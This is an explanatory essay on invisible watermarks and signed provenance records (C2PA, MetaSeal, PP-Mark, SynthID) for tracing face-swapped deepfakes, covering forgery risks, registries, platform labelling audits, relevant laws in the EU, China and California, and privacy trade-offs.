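A missing tag, like a broken semi-fragile tag, is very weak evidence about whether a picture is genuine. Deliberate removal is another possible reason for a missing tag. Traces of removal make that explanation more likely, but a lack of traces doesn't rule it out.

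Some researchers nevertheless suggest using tags to clear people or companies of blame. In *SoK*, Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) suggest that tags could help show whether a harmful picture came from the model blamed for it. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) makes the stronger claim that a provider of text should not be accountable for content without its mark. This would be reasonable if nobody could remove the mark, but if the same rule applied to images, the operator of an image generator could disown any harmful picture once someone had stripped its tag.

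### Three kinds of false tag

Someone may copy a tag from a genuine picture onto another picture. Ko and Kim tested this on Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, two tagging systems for AI-generated pictures. They transferred the tag from a single picture to unrelated ones. Tree-Ring's decoder accepted 95 percent of the copies on average, and Gaussian Shading's accepted all of them. The likely consequence, which Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *CSGuard*, is that an adversary copies a user's tag onto a malicious picture and the decoder attributes the picture to that user.

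An adversary may instead create a false tag by altering an image so that a decoder detects a tag in it. The adversary doesn't need a real tag to copy, because neural decoders can respond to tiny patterns that no encoder produced.

In the third kind, the tag is genuine. If Ben swaps the face in a newspaper's tagged portrait, the newspaper's robust tag may survive and correctly identify the portrait the fake was made from. It misleads only people who take it as proof that the newspaper published the altered picture.

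An investigator can compare the suspect picture with the registered original. If the two have nothing in common, the tag was probably copied, imitated or matched by chance, rather than left over from the original after someone altered it.

### Why a false tag can be worse than a missing one

A forger can choose the victim, whereas a chance match points to whoever happens to have a similar code. Ben could put Ana's tag on an illegal picture to make her look responsible, or put a newspaper's tag on a fake to pass it off as news.

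A forger could also put a generator's tag on a genuine photograph, so that real evidence looks AI-made. *On-Device Watermarking* warns that this could destroy public trust in tags, even if they work well when nobody is forging them. A forger might even plant false tags in bulk to bring this about. If a platform's scan correctly identified 1,800 fakes but also flagged 5,000 pictures with forged tags, only about a quarter of its matches would be right.

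Zhou and colleagues conclude that forgery is more harmful than removal, which they think does little damage to artists and the operators of image generators. That may be true for those groups, but removing a tag seriously harms a woman trying to trace a sexual deepfake of herself.

Designers have often concentrated on making tags robust when they needed to prevent forgery. Even a very robust tag can be easy to forge. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* distinguishes robustness from security, which includes resistance to forgery, and concludes that achieving both remains an open problem.

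### MetaSeal: signing a description of the picture

One defence is to make each tag fit only one picture. MetaSeal does this by hiding a signed description of the picture in its pixels:

1. An image-captioning model writes a short description of the picture.
2. The publisher signs the description with a private key, which produces a 512-bit signature.
3. The software puts the description and signature into a QR code, the square barcode that phones can scan.
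4. A neural network hides the QR code in the picture.
5. To check a copy, the software runs the same network backwards to recover the code. Anyone with the publisher's public key can then verify the signature.

A signature is useless if even one bit is wrong. If each of the 512 bits had a 1 percent chance of error, all of them would be right only about 0.6 percent of the time (0.99⁵¹²). The QR code helps because it contains extra data for correcting errors.

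Zhou and colleagues recovered every code from unaltered pictures, with an average PSNR of about 34 to 35 decibels. But verification became unreliable below a JPEG quality of about 84 out of 100, and many platforms may compress pictures more than that. Cropping away 5 percent of a picture reduced the verification rate to 97 percent, and cropping away 25 percent reduced it to 83 percent. Edits that changed more than a tenth of the pixels often made the code unreadable.

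An attacker without the private key cannot sign a new description but could try to reuse a genuine code. Zhou and colleagues first tried blending a valid code into a similar picture, then tried hiding the code with a substitute network they had trained. Neither attempt produced a readable code. They show examples of these failures but don't report how often forgeries succeed over a large set of pictures.

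Their protection also assumes that adversaries cannot obtain the original network. That is hard to reconcile with public checking, because the network that recovers a code can also hide one. If a publisher released the network, an adversary could copy a genuine code into another picture, and the signature would still be valid. Only comparing the signed description with the new picture could then expose the copy.

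That comparison may not detect a new face. A caption such as "a woman standing in front of a wall" fits thousands of portraits, and would probably still fit Ana's after Ben replaced her face. A more detailed description would help, but it needs a denser QR code, and Zhou and colleagues found that denser codes survive less processing.

### Should the tag survive a face swap?

Signed tags present the same conflict as semi-fragile and robust ones, because a tag must break after a face swap to be useful for authentication but survive it to be useful for tracing. Zhou and colleagues explain that making a tag survive more changes also lets more altered pictures pass verification and raises the risk of blaming the wrong source.

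MetaSeal favours authentication. If Ben's swap changes a large part of the portrait, the code may become unreadable, and the investigator would then lose the link to Ana. If her face takes up only a small part of the portrait, the code may survive with visible damage in the area he changed. That would be useful evidence, but Zhou and colleagues give no results for face swaps.

A system could report separately who signed the tag and whether the picture still fits the signed description. If the signature is valid but the description does not fit, someone has either altered the picture or copied its tag onto another one. An investigator could then compare the suspect picture with the original. The signature would still have to survive the face swap, which is hard to achieve because it contains so many bits.

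Gowal and colleagues suggest a defence that needs less space in the picture. For each tagged picture, the operator stores a fingerprint, which is a short list of numbers summarising what the picture looks like. A suspect picture passes the check only if it has the right tag and its fingerprint resembles a stored one. An unrelated picture with a copied tag would fail.

A face swap often leaves the pose and background unchanged, so the fake might still match the fingerprint of Ana's portrait. This would help with tracing, but it also means a match cannot show that the face is genuine. Fingerprints are expensive to store at scale, and chance matches increase as the database grows. Gowal and colleagues therefore expect operators to delete them after a set time.

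### PP-Mark: a tag with a public proof

PP-Mark, which Ko and Kim introduced in October 2026, is meant to let anyone check a tag without making tags easy to forge. It works only for AI-generated pictures. The software combines the generator operator's secret key with the text prompt and other settings to determine a pattern in the starting noise.

The quick check estimates the starting noise from the finished picture and scores how well it matches the expected pattern. The full check also requires a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the operator's key, that the pattern came from that key and belongs to this exact picture.

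Ko and Kim tested each decoder against an adversary with full access to it. The table gives the share of forged pictures that each system accepted for two image generators, with thresholds set for 1 percent false alarms.

| System | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| TrustMark and InvisMark | 100% | 100% |
| HiDDeN, Stable Signature, RingID and WIND | 100% | Not tested |
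| PP-Mark, score only | 76% | 11% |
| PP-Mark, score and proof | 0% | 0% |

The forgeries were also hard to see, with average PSNRs between 56 and 76 decibels for the six older systems in the first test. A threshold that wrongly accepts only one ordinary picture in 100 can still accept every picture an adversary has prepared.

The main reason to trust the full check's zeros in the last row is that changing a single pixel makes an existing proof invalid, and a forger would need the secret key or a way to break the cryptography to create a new one. The test results alone are weaker evidence, because finding no false acceptances in a sample of 100 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6 percent.

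The proof does have a weaker part. To save time, it examines only 32 of the 1,000 sampled positions in the pattern. If 125 positions were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be

C(875, 32) / C(1000, 32) ≈ 1.3 percent,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. If only 10 were wrong, the chance would be about 72 percent. Ko and Kim acknowledge that this check gives little assurance when there are few errors.

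The quicker check is less secure than some of the other results suggest. Ko and Kim report that it accepted less than 1 percent of pictures in a test of copied tags. But they copied those tags from Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, so the test doesn't show what would happen if someone copied a PP-Mark tag.

The full check has the opposite weakness and fails if a platform compresses the picture, though the quicker check still recognised 94 percent of heavily compressed pictures. The proof is also a separate 2.8-megabyte file that must accompany the picture, so a screenshot loses it just as it loses a signed record. Ko and Kim estimate that making a proof takes about 17 seconds. They also say an ordinary signature is simpler and preferable if people trust the signer and only need to know whether the pixels have changed.

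PP-Mark's proof adds evidence that the operator put a tag in the picture, rather than just signing a claim to have done so. This is useful for auditing an AI company, but it would be little help to a victim with a compressed copy of a face-swapped photograph.

### Who should be able to check a tag?

If anyone can check tags, Ana doesn't have to persuade a company to examine a picture for her. Journalists can check a result independently, and an operator cannot quietly deny that a harmful picture has its tag. Zhao and colleagues note that a California law requires AI providers to offer public detection tools, but *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), a study of tags in AI-generated text, reports that most providers keep their detectors secret.

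Secrecy matters because an adversary can also use a detector to check whether a removal or forgery attempt has worked. How much this helps depends on the kind of access. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* explains that yes-or-no answers allow trial and error, while scores or decoded messages make an attack far more efficient. The table above shows the extreme case, in which the adversary can study the whole decoder.

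A public website can be safer than a published decoder because it could give only a yes or no and limit the number of checks each visitor makes. Investigators could still receive the full message. Gowal and colleagues mention limits on queries as one defence. The drawback is that everyone has to trust the operator's answer, even about whether its own generator made a damaging picture.

A secret verification key can make forgery harder. In tests by Lai and colleagues, CSGuard's secret key cut the success rate of one copying attack from 100 to 28 percent. But only someone with the key can check the tag, so everyone else has to trust that person's result.

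*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* proposes a compromise for text. The provider splits the tag between two keys and publishes a detector for only one of them. An adversary who uses the public detector to change the tag may affect one half more than the other, and the provider can look for that imbalance. The paper concludes that the downside of public detection is "real but bounded". It is uncertain whether this would work for face tags, because they already have little room for a message and two signals can interfere with each other.

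Public checking is less of a problem for signed tags, because the public key can verify a signature but cannot create one. For the robust tags that might survive a face swap, a limited website seems the better choice for now. But a positive result from it should not be used to accuse anyone until someone has compared the suspect picture with the registered original.

Operators should also be cautious because some mistakes are hard to reverse. Gowal and colleagues point out that an operator can update a decoder at any time but cannot change the tags in pictures already circulating. If an adversary learns to forge an old version of the tag, the operator must either keep accepting that version, including forgeries, or stop recognising the genuine pictures that carry it.

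## What must be in place: registries, keys, detectors, platforms and law

A tag that survives a face swap and resists forgery can still be useless if other conditions aren't met. Someone must have tagged Ana's portrait before Ben copied it. A registry must hold an accurate entry for the tag, perhaps years later, and the secret keys must not have leaked. The platform showing the fake must check for the tag, or Ana must have access to a detector.

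A fake cannot be traced to its original if any of these parts fails. Suppose 20 percent of misused portraits are tagged, 90 percent of those tags remain readable, half of the fakes appear on platforms that check for tags, and the registry has a usable entry 95 percent of the time. If these conditions are independent, about 8.6 percent of the fakes will be traceable (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95). A perfect decoder would raise that only to 9.5 percent, whereas tagging twice as many portraits would raise it to 17 percent.

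### How a signed record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes the main standard for signed records. A camera, editing program or AI tool makes such a record, called a manifest, in three steps:

1. It writes statements about the file, for example that a camera captured it or that someone cropped it.
2. It computes a hash of the file's content, usually with SHA-256. The hash is a short string of digits, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one.
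3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key, then attaches the result to the file with a certificate that identifies the signer.

To check a file, software recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one, and verifies the signature against a list of trusted signers. If someone later crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest that points to the old one, so a record can contain a chain of edits.

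The signer is usually the company that sells the camera or software, according to Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024). To name Ana as the photographer, the record needs a separate, optional statement in which she proves she controls a particular online identity.

The hash fits only one exact file, so the record stops matching as soon as a platform shrinks or recompresses the portrait. The platform could sign a new record that documents the change. But according to C2PA's developer guidance, platforms that don't support the standard routinely remove or corrupt the old record and add nothing in its place.

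### How a tag can lead back to a lost record

C2PA calls the hash a hard binding, as opposed to a soft binding such as a tag or a fingerprint, which can survive processing.

Suppose a newspaper publishes Ana's portrait. Its software hides an identifier in the pixels, writes the same identifier into the manifest, and signs the manifest. The software must tag the image before signing the manifest, because adding the tag afterwards would change the image's hash. The newspaper also stores a copy of the manifest in a registry, which C2PA calls a manifest repository.

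If a social network strips the manifest from an image, a reader's browser can find the tag, send its identifier to the registry and get the manifest back. The browser must support the tagging method, and C2PA keeps a list of methods that such software can use. A face tag would need to be on that list before general-purpose software could look it up this way.

This arrangement helps because a picture has little room for data. The tag needs only enough bits for a reliable identifier, and the record can hold the date, the caption, the list of edits and a fingerprint that helps expose copied tags.

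A tag can also reveal a substituted record. If Ben replaces the newspaper's manifest with his own, his signature may be valid, but the tag still leads to the newspaper's manifest, which has an earlier date, and the reader can compare the two. If Ben also destroys the tag and adds a new one, the lookup returns only his manifest. A reader who expected the newspaper's signature can still see that Ben signed it.

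In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) worked out what a checker could conclude from a signed record, a tag and a fingerprint together. They listed 60 combinations of results, allowing for attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in each of those, either the attached record matched the file or the tag led to a stored record whose hash matched the file.

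The second route works if someone removed the record but left the picture data unchanged. If the platform also recompressed the portrait, the hash no longer matches, and Young and colleagues class the result as low confidence. They suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results, and recommend that companies make the weaker ones available to forensic investigators.

That policy would hide most of the results that could help Ana, because a face swap made from her portrait can never match the original's hash. C2PA's own examples are less strict. In one, a reader recovers the record of a news photograph that a social network has resized, then compares the two pictures by eye. This approach seems more useful for deepfakes, provided the software presents the result as an earlier version of the picture and not as confirmation that the copy is genuine.

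### Registries that are accurate and last

A registry contains whatever people submitted to it. C2PA allows publishers to add records to old photographs that had none, so the statements in such a record are only as reliable as the publisher. Young and colleagues stress that even a validated record "is not proof that the content is true". A trusted timestamp shows only that the record existed by a certain time. If Ben registers Ana's untagged portrait before she does, the timestamp will support his claim.

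Registries also have to last longer than the fakes circulate. In several of the 60 combinations, the tag is readable but its record is missing from the registry, and Young and colleagues call most of these indeterminate. If a newspaper closed and its registry went offline, the records for all its tagged pictures would go missing at once.

With many registries, the checker must also find the right one. C2PA describes a service that could match each tag to the registry that holds its record. A lookup may return no match or several (up to ten by default), so someone may have to choose between them. Young and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how best to run these registries and whether to centralise them. In Doctor Trigger, by Lee and colleagues, the publisher runs the check, so a reader must already know which publisher to ask.

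### Keys, and what Nikon's cameras certified

A signature is not trustworthy if the wrong devices or programs can produce it. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released software that added its Authenticity Service, based on the C2PA standard, to the Z6III camera. The photographer Adam Horshack soon showed that the camera could be made to sign images fraudulently. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then decided to revoke every certificate it had issued.

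The signatures on the false images were cryptographically valid. They correctly showed that a Nikon camera had signed the files, but not that it had photographed the scenes in them. Even a camera with no faults has a similar limit. If Ben displays his fake on a good screen and photographs it, the camera may sign the result as a genuine capture because it did photograph the screen.

Revoking a certificate works only if checking software detects the revocation. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites continued to accept the falsified images. Genuine photographs signed with the certificate also lose its support when it is revoked. If the fault was present from the launch, as seems likely, even the earliest signatures could not all be trusted.

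Young and colleagues explain why signing on a personal device is hard to secure. Data centre administrators want the signing service to work properly, but the owner of an ordinary computer can alter any program on it, and an altered program may be able to use the signing key without extracting it. Phones are safer because they can detect some kinds of tampering, and cameras need special secure hardware. Certificates under version 2.3 of the C2PA standard can indicate how secure the signing device was, but there is no settled way to explain this to the public.

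A similar choice is where to add the tag. If an app on Ana's phone adds it, every user of the app has a copy of the encoder, which an adversary can study. If the platform's servers add it, the encoder is easier to protect, but the untagged original remains on her phone.

### SynthID in public use

SynthID is an example of tagging at a very large scale. In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, Kohli (2026) announced on 7 October 2026 that Google was launching its SynthID detector as a standalone site. Until then, only selected journalists, researchers and other testers could use it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that the detector recognises SynthID tags in output from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon".

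Google says it has tagged more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, along with 240,000 years of audio. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) put the total at just over 100 billion images and videos in May 2026. That increase averages more than half a billion items a day. Google's checking tools in Search, the Gemini app and Chrome handle about one million requests a day, so people check very few of the tagged items. Most tags can therefore make a difference only if a platform reads them automatically.

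One of the detector's two answers, "Watermark detected", means that an AI model that uses SynthID probably made or edited the file. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that a tag can mean that AI edited only part of a picture. Simons (2026) therefore goes too far in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* by writing that a SynthID tag "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file.

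For video and audio, the detector marks the segments that contain a tag, but for a still image it reports only whether there is one. If Ana used an AI editor to remove a lamp post from behind her, the detector should find a tag even though her face is unchanged. Young and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this by making a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph, then using the tag to discredit it. A signed record could counter this by showing the original picture and the area that changed.

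A "Watermark not detected" result is much weaker evidence than a detection. Rijo quotes the site's warning that "This is not a general AI detector." The picture may come from a tool that doesn't use SynthID, or heavy processing may have damaged the tag.

A clean result is more useful when a larger share of fakes come from tools whose tags the detector can read. Suppose a suspect portrait is equally likely to be genuine or an AI fake, and the detector finds 95 percent of the tags. If half of such fakes come from tools that add SynthID, a clean result lowers the chance that the portrait is fake from 50 to about 34 percent. If only a tenth do, it falls to about 48 percent, so the result is almost useless.

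The site doesn't publish accuracy rates. In Google's own tests of SynthID-O, at a 0.1 percent false positive rate, the software detected 99.72 percent of tags after the most damaging processing, compared with 83.37 percent for the next best system.

The detector is free, but users must sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account, and Google limits daily use and bans automated bulk checks. These restrictions make it harder to remove tags by testing repeated edits against the detector, but they also prevent a newsroom from scanning an archive.

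Other companies' detectors cover less. Simons notes that OpenAI's site reads only the SynthID tags that OpenAI's own tools added. Constantin mentions a Reuters investigation in which Meta's checker missed cropped copies of images from Meta's generator. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found detectors for only six of 13 AI companies and fooled all but one.

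### What AI marks and face tags each miss

SynthID marks AI output and face tags mark real photographs, so they help in different cases. The table assumes that Ben uses Ana's portrait as the base picture and that any tags survive.

| | Ben's tool marks its output | Ben's tool adds no mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's portrait had a robust tag** | A sign that AI was involved, and a link to the original | A link to the original |
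| **Ana's portrait had no tag** | A sign that AI was involved | Nothing |

The top left result is best for Ana, but it requires both tags to remain readable, and the second tag may have damaged the first. If Ana is the face donor, only the bottom row applies, whatever she did to her own photographs.

Ben can put himself in the right-hand column by choosing a suitable tool, such as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from such models to have no marks. A user who runs the software on their own computer can often delete any tagging step the developer included. DeepFaceLab and SimSwap, which researchers use in many tests of face tags, are freely available programs of this kind. For fakes made with them, the only tag may be one in the original photograph.

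### Do platforms keep and show the signals?

Platforms have promised to label AI content, and several tests have checked whether they do. In one test, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in autumn 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

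A smaller audit by Indicator in March 2026, described in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found some improvement. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. All the content came from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and Indicator did not try to evade labelling, so this content should have been easy to label.

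One reason is that companies put the information in different places. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from IPTC, the press industry's standards body, explains that Meta AI uses a metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not appear to read. OpenAI and Google use C2PA records instead. Another reason is that platforms sometimes use the data only internally, without showing it to users, as Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator.

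Signed records often disappear altogether. For a Washington Post report included in the AI Incident Database, journalists made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms. None kept the record or let users see it, and only YouTube gave any indication that the video was artificial.

These tests cover AI content, mostly with standard metadata. Checking real photographs for tags would require more work from platforms, which would have to run a separate decoder for each tagging system on every upload. Each decoder would also add false matches. If ten decoders each wrongly matched one untagged picture in a million, about ten untagged pictures in a million would produce a false match. Platforms handle metadata unevenly, so it seems unlikely that many would run these decoders voluntarily.

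### What the law requires

The main rule in the European Union is Article 50 of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems for generating or manipulating content must mark the output in a machine-readable format, and those who use such systems, called deployers, must disclose deepfakes (Kovalchuk, 2026, *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*).

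A face-swap app on the EU market should therefore mark its output. But the Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so the duty to disclose a deepfake would probably not apply to Ben.

The EU gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August four more months to start marking their output (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). This period ended on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

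On the same day, the EU banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban may matter more to victims than the marking rule, because it applies whether or not anyone tagged the picture.

A code of practice explains how companies can meet the Article 50 duties. It is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), and independent experts drew it up (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

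Ball objects that a company can satisfy the marking rule while the people who see a picture learn nothing from the mark. Someone who receives a marked image in a group chat still needs a detector and has to think to use it.

China's rules on "deep synthesis" also apply to AI content. Young and colleagues explain that providers must mark generated or edited material, keep logs and put conspicuous labels on content that could mislead the public. The rules also forbid deleting, altering or hiding the labels. More detailed labelling measures for AI-generated content took effect in September 2025.

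California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to covering real photographs. The dates below come from Young and colleagues' January 2026 summary. Legislators were still amending the act then, so the dates may have changed.

| Rule | Who must act | Does it cover real photographs? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Only after AI generation or manipulation |
| China, deep synthesis rules | Providers of AI services, and anyone handling the labels | Only after AI editing |
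| California, from August 2026 | Providers of AI generators | Only after AI alteration |
| California, from January 2027 | Large online platforms | Yes, if the file already has suitable provenance data |
| California, from January 2028 | Makers of new cameras and other recording devices | Yes, if the user chooses to add provenance data |

None of these rules requires anyone to tag an ordinary photograph. California's camera rule comes closest, but it only gives users the option to include hidden data, which need not be a tag designed to survive a face swap.

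The platform rule could reduce the loss of signed records, since large platforms would have to keep the data where technically feasible and let users inspect it. The rule covers data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. Tags from a research system such as FakeTagger would probably not be covered on their own, but a tag used as a C2PA soft binding might be.

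Young and colleagues criticise the California act for requiring AI marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible, because skilled people can still remove the best invisible tags and novices can remove visible ones. They also worry that platforms will have to show unsigned metadata, such as a camera's date field, which anyone can edit, and that a false date could then look official.

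### The privacy cost of a lasting tag

A tag used to trace Ana's portrait may also reveal who she is. If all her photographs contain her account number, anyone with the decoder can group them without consulting the registry. The group might include a work portrait, a dating profile photo and a picture from a protest, and a name attached to one would identify her in all three. Deleting the metadata would not remove the tag, and cropping might not either.

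Giving each picture its own random number prevents this kind of grouping. If accounts average 100 pictures each, the tag needs only about seven more bits to keep the same rate of chance matches. But the registry can still connect the pictures, so Ana has to trust whoever runs it, and a court or a thief might obtain the list.

C2PA recommends that registries let creators remove or redact their records and decide which ones the public can search. Nobody can recall the copies of a tagged picture. But if the tag is a random number, deleting its registry entry makes the tag meaningless to anyone who hasn't kept a copy of the entry. Deleting the entry also means Ana can no longer trace a fake through that tag.

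Signed records pose a similar risk because a signing certificate can reveal who signed. Microsoft has released a prototype for more private signing and is exploring methods ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity.

The people who most need to prove that a picture is real may also face the most danger if they are identified. A citizen journalist who films civil unrest, one of C2PA's examples, may have good reason to leave out any data that could lead to her. But Young and colleagues warn that as signed records become common, viewers may grow suspicious of genuine footage that lacks them.

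Checking a picture also means giving up some privacy. To use Google's detector on a sexual deepfake of herself, Ana would have to sign in and upload it. Rijo reports that Google deletes the upload after giving the result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours.

Tracing an altered portrait rarely requires the owner's name. A registry could return the original picture and its date, which are usually enough to expose a face swap. It could release the name only with Ana's consent or under a court order. But if the original is a private photograph, showing it to every stranger who has a copy of the fake would do further harm. For such pictures, the registry could compare the two versions itself and report only whether the faces differ.
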